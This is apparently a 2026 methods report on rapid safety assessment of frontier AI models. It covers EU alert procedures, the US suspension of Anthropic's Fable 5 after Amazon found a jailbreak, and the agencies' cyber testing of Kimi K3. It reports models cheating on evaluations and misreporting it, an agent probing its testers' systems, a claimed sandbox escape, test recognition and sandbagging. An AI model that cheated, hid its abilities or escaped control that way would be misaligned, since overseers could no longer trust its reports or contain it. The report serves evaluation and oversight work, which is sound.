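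The European Commission's *Article 90* text allows an alert when the panel has reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities relevant to the second ground if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons, give a point of contact at the developer, and include anything else the panel considers relevant.

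Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), members can start preparing an alert on their own initiative, but a simple majority of the panel must approve it (31 votes if all 60 seats are filled). Members may not work for an AI provider or hold a contract with one that could affect their independence, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest. With the support of a third of the panel, they can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse.

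After receiving an alert and informing the AI Board, on which the member states sit, the Commission may act through the AI Office but does not have to. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) lists requesting documents, evaluating the model and requesting measures from the developer as possible actions. The Commission can also designate the model as having systemic risk, which brings extra duties such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

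The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems and, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the changes, finds that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The Commission's online text still contained Article 90 in September, so the amendment appears to have kept the alert.

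The procedure suits a growing danger better than a sudden one. Article 90 sets no deadline for the panel or the Commission, and collecting 31 votes could take longer than a weekend. A silence procedure, which counts members who do not object as agreeing, would help, and the panel's rules may allow one. The panel can also meet at short notice or outside its routine. According to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

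In the United States, the most consequential warning of 2026 travelled by telephone.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic launched two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations that would use it to find and fix software flaws.

Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 and found a way past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) describe what happened next in *The week that changed AI*. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day and added that he was also worried about the cyber capabilities of other companies' models. Axios' *How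 Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

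Lutnick eased the order two weeks later, on 26 June, by allowing approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations were approved. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

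### The government's grounds

News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) points out that Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary. He cited export laws on technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is odd, because the rule concerns military-intelligence users from particular countries, such as Russia and China, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. It also expresses doubt that letting someone send prompts to a model counts as exporting it.

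Officials gave their reasons elsewhere. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports a post by White House adviser David Sacks, who wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Other officials called the order a last resort. One told Axios that competing models did not worry the government in the same way because none had reached Mythos's level.

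The government argued that the model behind Fable 5 could do things no other model could, and that somebody had got past the barrier that kept those abilities from the public. By that reasoning, even a modest demonstration is alarming, because the next person to get past the barrier might do something much worse.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, Kessler said such work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He added that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

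Kessler's account is plausible even though the order came only a day after Jassy's call. Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. But this evidence would also fit a government that had nearly decided to act and used Amazon's finding as the occasion.

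### The company's objection

Anthropic replied that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the flaws that Fable 5 found were minor and already known, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any jailbreak. It added that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic thought that holding every developer to this standard would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

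On 30 June Anthropic reported a fuller comparison, in which three less capable models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a fact it had not mentioned on 12 June. Writing such code is more serious than spotting a known bug, but every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

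Anthropic had a stake in these results, so outside opinions matter. The company showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that software defenders normally ask, and that the government's response was out of proportion. In *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, a Wall Street Journal reporter told Sy and Hudgins that many experts who had seen the report agreed.

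The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking as saying the company at first refused to do anything. A source close to Anthropic denies that it refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company had earlier made a weaker claim, that Anthropic had announced its plans several times and officials had not objected.

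Much of the technical dispute comes from Anthropic and the government not agreeing on the question. Anthropic showed that Amazon's examples did not require Mythos-level ability, while the government feared what else the technique might unlock. Both could be right. Testers could have settled the matter by trying the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 completes and weaker models do not. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but the retests it describes cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

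### What remains undisclosed

Outsiders know Amazon's report mainly through Anthropic and the experts who have read it. The government has not explained what its own evaluation tested or why it allowed only 90 minutes. Nolan found it unclear whether officials had asked Amazon to test the model. She also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported this, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

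On 18 June, the seventh day, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked for much of the missing information. In their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), they asked Lutnick 12 questions, including which technical evaluations supported the order, who had prepared them, whether unrestricted models had the same ability, when officials first raised their concern with the developer, and what would have to change before the order could end. An assessor should ask similar questions on the first day.

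The criteria for ending the order are still vague. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He kept the right to restore the controls. He had eased the order on 26 June, citing the department's review of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the jailbreak concerns.

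### What the reversal shows about the first judgment

The lifting of the order does not prove that the order was a false alarm. Anthropic changed the product in the meantime, and a government that had found a real danger would also have lifted the order after a repair. The company trained a new filter that, by its own count, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often.

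Suppose a reversal within three weeks had a 70 per cent chance if the danger was real, because Anthropic would hurry to fix it, and a 90 per cent chance if it was not. Someone who had put the probability of real danger at 50 per cent should lower it only to 44 per cent after the reversal. The repair is also weak evidence for the government's position, since a company whose main product is offline has strong reason to fix even a trivial fault.

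Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, the first judgment probably overstated the danger. But the statement comes from the company, and strong safeguards can still have a serious gap.

The reversal shows that the order was an interim measure the government could undo, which is a point in the order's favour. But users lost access for 18 days, and Nolan reports a British MP's statement that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. The episode also left the law unsettled. A customer, Legion LegalTech, sued over the order on 23 June, but Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the case ended after access returned.

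### The first-day checks on this case

| Check | Answer | Can the public evidence answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim? | Amazon's prompts led Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one | Partly; the details come from Anthropic |
| Who made it, and what do they gain? | Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from a shutdown | Mostly; it is unclear whether the government requested the test |
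| Can others reproduce it? | Anthropic reviewed the technique and trained a filter against it | No; outsiders lack the prompts and the number of attempts |
| Can available models do the same? | Anthropic says yes for everything in the report, and several outside experts broadly agree | Partly; nobody has published results on harder tasks |
| What decision does the answer serve? | Whether to leave Fable 5 online, have Anthropic repair it or restrict it | Yes |
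| When is the last useful moment? | Officials set a limit of 90 minutes | No; they gave no reason for it |
| What is the question? | The government published none | No |

Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, so its warning is hard to dismiss as an attack on a competitor. This is evidence that Amazon was sincere, but not that what it found was severe. The calls from the other companies add little evidence unless those companies ran their own tests, and Axios does not report that they did.

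Officials could have completed two of the unanswered checks on the afternoon of 12 June. They had Amazon's report, and anyone could use GPT-5.5. Running the same prompts on both models would probably have taken a few hours, longer than the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic. If officials did run this comparison, they have not published the results.

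## Testing a new model in a few days

A team with a week can run only a few tests properly, and the question it wrote on the first day should decide which ones. The most useful public example is the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British AISI and the American CAISI. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The agencies published their finding on 23 July. (CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name that Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) uses.)

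### Choosing the tests

A test is worth running if its result could change the decision, earlier models have taken it under the same conditions, and strong models still score differently on it.

K3 became famous for its scores on general benchmarks, but those scores were a poor guide to its cyber capability. It did much worse at breaking into networks, the ability a hospital's security chief needed to know about. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible explanation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained little that could teach K3 to hack. But the accusation is unproven, and K3's weakness at hacking may need no special explanation, since open-weight models already trailed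 the leaders in hacking by several months.

Baselines can rest on fewer runs than they appear to. In UK AISI's published results for its cyber range "The Last Ones", some older models had 15 runs at budgets up to 10 million tokens but only 5 at budgets up to 100 million. With only five runs, one lucky run can noticeably shift the average.

Tasks that every model passes or every model fails cannot distinguish between models. The most informative tasks are ones that a model of roughly the expected strength would pass about half the time. On The Last Ones, the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached step 11 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. Testers could therefore tell whether a new model falls below, between or above them.

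That range is becoming too easy for the leading models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) used new ranges with stronger defences, and neither model completed the hardest one. A range that no model has finished can still be worth a couple of runs if finishing it would change the decision.

### What the agencies ran on Kimi K3

The published results come from two tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. Its 41 tasks use flaws found after 2023 in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. A model earns partial credit for progress, such as crashing the program or gaining access to memory that should be off limits. The top level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. TechInformed's *Open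 weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports 16 graded abilities along the way.

The other test was The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to complete 32 steps that end in data theft. K3 had 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
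|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% on average |
| Tasks reaching arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones, out of 10 | 1 | None reported | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3's average of 17 steps includes the run it completed. If that run counts as 32 steps, the other nine averaged about 15. The average is also a rough measure of progress because, as TechInformed points out, the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Going from step 11 to 17 may therefore be a bigger advance than going from 5 to 11.

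UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the completed run that K3 could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, once somebody had directed it to and given it initial access. The narrow claim is appropriate because the simulated network has a deliberate route through it, no defenders, and no penalty for setting off alarms. A hospital with a working security team would be a harder target, though many small organisations have no such team.

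### What they left out

The agencies ran only some of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not explain the problem. One plausible obstacle is secrecy. Whoever runs the server can read every prompt, so a tester who sends it unpublished tasks may never be able to reuse them.

The selection left gaps. CAISI had to base its estimate of K3's overall cyber capability on ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had compared earlier models on 70 short tasks covering skills such as cryptography, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and attacks on websites. AISI planned to test K3 the same way once its weights were public. The July assessment also did not cover biology or any other danger besides cyberattacks.

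With more time, an assessment can cover more. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It compares general ability and cyber capability, and has separate findings on safeguards and security. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capability to be similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. For K3, three weeks would have been too long if the aim was to warn people before the weights came out.

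The agencies also did not report on what K3 might do without being asked to attack anything. This omission looked important by August, when Khanna wrote that K3 had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet. Khanna quoted the researcher who discovered the escape, who blamed it on the model's readiness to pursue a goal by any means.

The agencies updated their page on 12 August without noting what they had changed. The main figures appear to be the original ones, since Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported the same ExploitBench results on 24 July, and The Decoder reported the same range results at about that time. A one-line note describing the changes would have saved readers from having to check the page against earlier coverage.

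### Access and elicitation

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, testers usually have to work through somebody else's server, so speed becomes a problem. Ten runs of The Last Ones at the full limit use up to a billion tokens in total. To finish them in five days, the connection must handle about 2,300 tokens a second around the clock, not counting other tests. Testers should therefore start the longest test first and fit short tasks around it. They should also save the model's exact name and version with every result, because the developer might update it during the week.

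Having the weights solves those problems, but testers then need enough hardware to run the model. TechInformed reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2.8 terabytes of memory. An oversight body that wants to test such a model on the day its weights become available must reserve the machines in advance.

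Elicitation can raise a model's score a great deal, so for a fair comparison, testers should first run the new model with the same agent software, tools and budget as the older ones. They can then use part of the remaining time to try to raise its score, for example by applying the developer's recommended settings or rewriting confusing instructions. The report should give both scores. If testers compare a carefully tuned new model with untuned old ones, they may mistake the effect of their tuning for a capability jump.

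Testers should do any tuning on practice tasks, because rewriting the prompt until the model passes a particular test may give away part of the solution.

Much of the benefit comes from fixing simple faults. A tool that returns an error on every call can make a strong model look incapable, and a tester who reads two or three failed runs on the first evening will usually notice the fault. AISI did no special elicitation in its comparison of open-weight models and expected that it had slightly underestimated them. This is a reasonable shortcut for a first finding, provided the testers disclose it.

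### Setting the token budget

The agencies gave K3 the same limit of 100 million tokens per run that AISI had used for earlier models on The Last Ones, so the results are comparable. A lower limit would have saved time but might have ended some runs before they succeeded.

Money was unlikely to be the main constraint. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even with the most expensive models, ten runs cost less than $1,000. Connection time and staff time are harder to find in launch week.

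Testers should plot each model's progress against the tokens it has used. If the line is still rising at the token limit, the score is a lower bound, but a flat line is harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11, and AISI warns that such a stall may mean the model either lacked a hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. If planning was the problem, a human partner or better agent software could do it for the model. A criminal with some experience might need only a few minutes to get the model past the point where it stopped.

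### Testing capability and safeguards separately

Testers should record refusals separately from failed attempts, because someone who jailbreaks the model can use abilities that its refusals hid. If a model refuses 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test and solves half of the rest, it scores 20 per cent, but its ability may be closer to 50 per cent. Sometimes testers can get past refusals by asking again. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in AISI's testing, and a few repeat attempts were enough.

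For the K3 comparison, the agencies disabled the American models' system-level safeguards, as is usual practice. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The table compares what the models can do, but ordinary users can only get the public versions of the American models, which have their safeguards switched on. In July 2026 an unskilled attacker might therefore have got more help from K3 than from a far more capable American model that refused to cooperate.

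Even strong safeguards on K3 would have reassured people only until its weights came out. With so little time before then, the agencies were right to focus on capability.

### How much ten runs can show

A model's performance varies between runs, so a handful of runs gives only a rough estimate of its success rate. The table shows 95 per cent confidence intervals for some results of the kind testers get in a week. Each interval is, loosely, the range of true success rates that would not make the observed result surprising.

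| Result | 95% range for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 successes in 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 7 in 10 | 35% to 93% |
| 0 in 41 | 0% to 9% |

If the true success rate is p, the chance that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. When there are no successes, the upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 2.5 per cent. For 41 runs, (1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.025 gives p = 8.6 per cent.

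Zero successes in 41 tasks is therefore compatible with a model that writes a full exploit for one flaw in every twelve. The calculation also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the flaws that matter, but all 41 were in one unusually well-studied piece of software. The result is little evidence of how the model would do against the old programs that run a hospital's scanners.

K3 succeeded in only one run, so its true success rate is much less certain and could be anywhere from 0.3 to 45 per cent. The success may have been a fluke, or K3 may be a dependable attacker that was unlucky in testing. The difference would matter to a criminal who can keep trying. If each attempt cost $46, as it did for GLM-5.2, one success would cost about $100 on average at a 45 per cent success rate and more than $15,000 at 0.3 per cent. Real attackers also risk detection each time they fail, which would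 raise the cost further.

If K3 had completed no runs, the agencies still could not have concluded that it was unable to complete one. A model that succeeds 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of failing ten runs in a row. Testers would need 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.

Small differences between models mean just as little. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and UK AISI later reported 3 of 10 for the same model. That difference is too small to show an improvement.

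The exploit results are the strongest evidence that K3 was weaker than the American models. K3's 1 in 10 is hard to tell apart from GPT-5.5's 3 in 10, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much more than half the time. A gap as large as the one between K3 and the best model, which scored 7 in 10, would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time. But if two models had the same ability, the chance that one would produce all 20 full exploits and the other none would be less than one in a million. This is only an approximation because the American figure is an average over several models, but no reasonable correction would eliminate the difference.

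The conclusion that K3 was significantly behind is therefore based mainly on ExploitBench, and the conclusion that it could carry out a whole attack on a weak network is based on one run.

### Why the result is a floor

A week of testing can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do. A failed run may mean only that the testers had the wrong tools or stopped too soon. After the weights are released, other people can spend months retraining the model on hacking examples and building better software around it.

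A model can improve between launches. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for an earlier version.

A developer's account of a model's limits doesn't establish an upper limit on its abilities either. On 24 October, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In December, AISI found that K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, making it the first open-weight model to do so. Both may be true, since the model might have been even more dangerous without the changes. But anyone who inferred from the announcement that K3.1 Pro was a weak attacker would have been wrong.

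The floor applies only to the conditions of the test. Because The Last Ones has no defenders, a model that finishes it half the time could still fail against nearly every well-run company. Testers can therefore underestimate what a model can do and also overestimate how often it would succeed in practice. The wording of the finding should distinguish capability from success in practice. "K3 wrote no full exploit for 41 browser flaws in this test" is accurate, but "K3 cannot write full exploits" goes beyond the evidence.

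### Stopping when the answer is clear

Testers usually fix the number of runs beforehand, say ten for every task. This wastes time on tasks whose results are already clear. If a model passes a task in all ten runs, its true success rate is probably above 72 per cent, but if it passes in only five, the rate could be anywhere from 23 to 77 per cent. Both figures assume that the testers had no prior opinion about the rate. Testers will learn more from another run on the task with mixed results.

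Adaptive stopping uses this difference to save runs. AISI's *Early Stopping* explains how Inspect, the institute's software for running evaluations, can stop repeating a task once results are consistent and concentrate on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. AISI has also built a free tool, optstop, that makes these decisions using a statistical rule.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes how optstop decides when to stop testing. After each result, the tool calculates a credible interval, the range in which the true score probably lies, both for repeated runs of one task and for a whole group of tasks. For the group, it combines evidence from all the tasks while allowing some to be harder than others, which also corrects for unequal numbers of runs. It stops testing when the interval is narrow enough or when more runs no longer change it. Otherwise, testing continues to the planned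 end.

The main risk of stopping early is missing rare successes. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will fail ten in a row about 90 per cent of the time, so a tool that stops after a run of failures might stop before the first success. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop therefore requires more data before stopping. For a severe danger, testers may prefer to turn off early stopping.

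Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* sets out the method in full. Its validation used 200 tasks with ten repeats each, or 2,000 runs. The tool reached the same overall conclusions with 57 to 97 per cent fewer runs, needing only 60 in the best case.

A team testing a model like K3 is unlikely to save as much. The trials used public benchmarks such as mathematics and science questions, and most of the saving came from cutting a generous number of repeats. Ten runs on one cyber range leave little to cut. The tool would help more with a large set of short tasks, where it could free up connection time for the range. AISI likewise notes that leaner designs save fewer runs, but that each long run saved is worth more.

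Testers have to set the stopping rule before they see the results. Suppose a model's true success rate is 10 per cent and the testers stop at its first success. If they report successes divided by runs, they will report 26 per cent on average, because a success on the first run counts as 100 per cent. Stopping at the first success is fine if they only want to know whether the model can do the task at all. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues likewise argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that the amount of data should depend on the purpose, since ranking models and choosing one for a job require different degrees of certainty.

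Testers also have to run the tasks in random order, because an early stop will inflate the score if the easy ones come first. Before relying on optstop, a team can try it on a finished evaluation, or let it report where it would have stopped while the full test continues.

Adaptive stopping determines the number of runs, but the length of each run has to be set separately. If a model needs 50 million tokens to finish a range, a thousand runs limited to 20 million tokens each would give a very precise but useless estimate of a zero success rate.

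### Leaked questions

A model may have seen the answers to a test during training. This could have happened with ExploitBench because it is public and uses flaws that people have already found and discussed. Seeing the answers would have raised K3's score, so it cannot explain why K3 wrote no full exploits. It could explain part of the American models' lead if they had seen more of the answers than K3.

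Testers can check for leaks by comparing a model's results on flaws announced before its training data ends with its results on those announced after. A sharp drop on the newer flaws suggests the model memorized some answers, though with 41 tasks the two groups will be small. Unpublished tests are better protection, but they stay unpublished only if testers are careful about whose servers they use.

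### Cheating

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a route that is outside the task or against its rules. For example, a model might look up the solution or interfere with the software that runs the test. AISI does not assume that the model means to deceive anyone, but the score is misleading whether or not it does.

All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the July 2026 study tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. At that rate, ten runs would contain at least one attempt about 78 per cent of the time. AISI searched the records with another AI model, tuned to avoid false accusations. The model probably missed some cases, so AISI treats the counts as minimums. More capable models did not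 cheat consistently more or less than weaker ones, which suggests that how a developer trains a model matters a good deal.

Asking a model whether it cheated is an unreliable check. The models did not always admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better, because it often did not mention the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

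AISI says it manually reviews records of what the model did for every capability evaluation it publishes and that, as far as it knows, no undetected cheating has inflated those results. These reviews take time, and AISI worries that pressure to move quickly will make them difficult. It also says cheating seriously affected METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The record of K3's one completed run mattered more than any other. If that success had not been genuine, the result would have been 0 in 10, and no completed attack would have supported the claim that K3 could attack a weak network on its own. One person could check such a record in a fraction of the time it takes to produce ten new ones.

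An impossible task is another useful check, since a model can pass it only by cheating. AISI discovered this by accident when it set up a task incorrectly. The model was so persistent that it tried to get into the institute's own test systems from outside and set off a security alert. This caused no damage, but testers who want to repeat the experiment on purpose should first make sure that their isolation works.

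### Models that recognise a test

A test environment contains many clues to what it is. UK AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in an isolated environment and tried to hide the agent's location from it. The agent still named the institute and identified one of the human operators.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. If the model completes an attack, it has shown the ability whether or not it detected the test. A failure is weaker evidence of inability, because the model may have held back, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests of safeguards and conduct are the least reliable, since a model could behave well only when it detects a test. A three-day assessment should therefore trust evidence that a model did something more than evidence that it declined to.

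Besides removing such clues, testers can briefly train a copy of the model on correct solutions to similar tasks. If its score rises sharply after a little training, it probably had the ability already. Testers need the weights or the developer's help to do this, so an outside team testing K3 without Moonshot's help would have had to wait until the weights were public.

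## Telling a jump from the existing trend

AI models improve all the time, so a new model that sets a record may only be continuing the existing trend. To find out whether it is a capability jump, an assessor has to compare its score with the score projected for that date from the earlier trend. Launch publicity rarely includes this projection, so the assessor usually has to calculate it.

### Time horizons and doubling times

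Percentage scores are poor for tracking trends because they stop at 100 and depend on how hard the tasks are. Many testers instead use a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a chosen probability. METR's headline figures use a probability of 50 per cent, while AISI prefers 80 per cent.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives each of its short cyber tasks a human completion time, based on timing experts for more than a third of the tasks and on expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's successes and failures to estimate how long a task the model would complete four times out of five. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the set, because models struggle with some things that people do quickly.

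Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so testers describe the trend by its doubling time. If the horizon doubles every D months, then

expected growth after m months = 2^(m/D), and

months of progress in a g-fold gain = D × log₂(g).

In February 2026 AISI estimated D at 4.7 months. On that trend, a model two months newer than the previous best should have a horizon about 1.3 times as long. If its horizon is three times as long, the gain equals about 7.4 months of progress, which puts the model 5.4 months ahead of the trend.

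The answer depends heavily on which trend the assessor uses. AISI's estimate of the doubling time in November 2025 had been eight months, and on that trend the same threefold gain equals 12.7 months of progress. Later in 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put METR's doubling time at about 3.6 months for a set of mostly software tasks, which would make the gain worth 5.7 months. If the trend has sped up, an assessor who uses an old doubling time will count part of that speed-up as a jump.

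AISI also checked how much its estimated doubling time of 4.7 months depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time moved the estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the threefold gain would equal between 6.5 and 7.9 months of progress. That range is small compared with the difference between using November's trend and using February's.

Horizons are less reliable than doubling times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But if the human times were all too long or too short by as much as individual people's times typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. This error cancels out when an assessor compares two models on the same tasks, but not when the assessor compares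 one organisation's horizon for a new model with another organisation's trend. A factor of 2.3 could then be mistaken for more than five months of progress.

Models also scatter around any trend line. A model five months ahead of the trend is probably a jump if past models usually landed within two months of it, but may not be if they often missed by four. There is also a selection effect, because people call for a rapid assessment when a score looks surprisingly high, and some of those scores are partly luck.

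### Putting several tests on one scale

Different models have often taken different tests. To compare them, testers borrow a method from educational testing called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. In a common version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If one model took tests A and B and another took B and C, their results on B connect the two, so both can go on one scale. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into a single number.

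UK AISI and CAISI used a scale inspired by this theory for Kimi K3, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Chess ratings use the same convention. The effect on a percentage depends on where the model starts:

| Success rate before | After a gain of 400 points |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9% |
| 50% | 91% |
| 90% | 99% |

All three rows show the same gain in ability, but the press would probably notice only the middle one. A jump can therefore fail to show up on an easy benchmark.

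The error grows when a score comes from only one benchmark, as K3's overall cyber score did. If ExploitBench's 41 tasks were equally hard and a model solved half of them on a single try each, the 95 per cent margin on its ability would be about ±106 points, nearly a factor of two in its odds of solving a task. With ten times as many tasks, the margin would be about ±34 points.

The other source of error is that a model can be unusually good or bad at writing exploits, the one skill that ExploitBench measures. Its score would then misrepresent its overall ability, no matter how many browser flaws the testers added.

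The units also come from the mathematical model, so a claim that progress on a combined scale has doubled in speed is worth checking against another measure, such as time horizons.

### Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access to only about 50 companies, citing safety. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model solved 73 per cent of expert-level "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step range, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

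The 73 per cent result can't show a jump by itself, because a year of fast progress might have produced it anyway. The comparison on the range is better evidence, because Opus 4.6 was only two months older and had the same limit of 100 million tokens. But a difference in steps can't be converted into months of progress, since some steps are much harder than others. AISI was suitably modest in April when it called the model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly.

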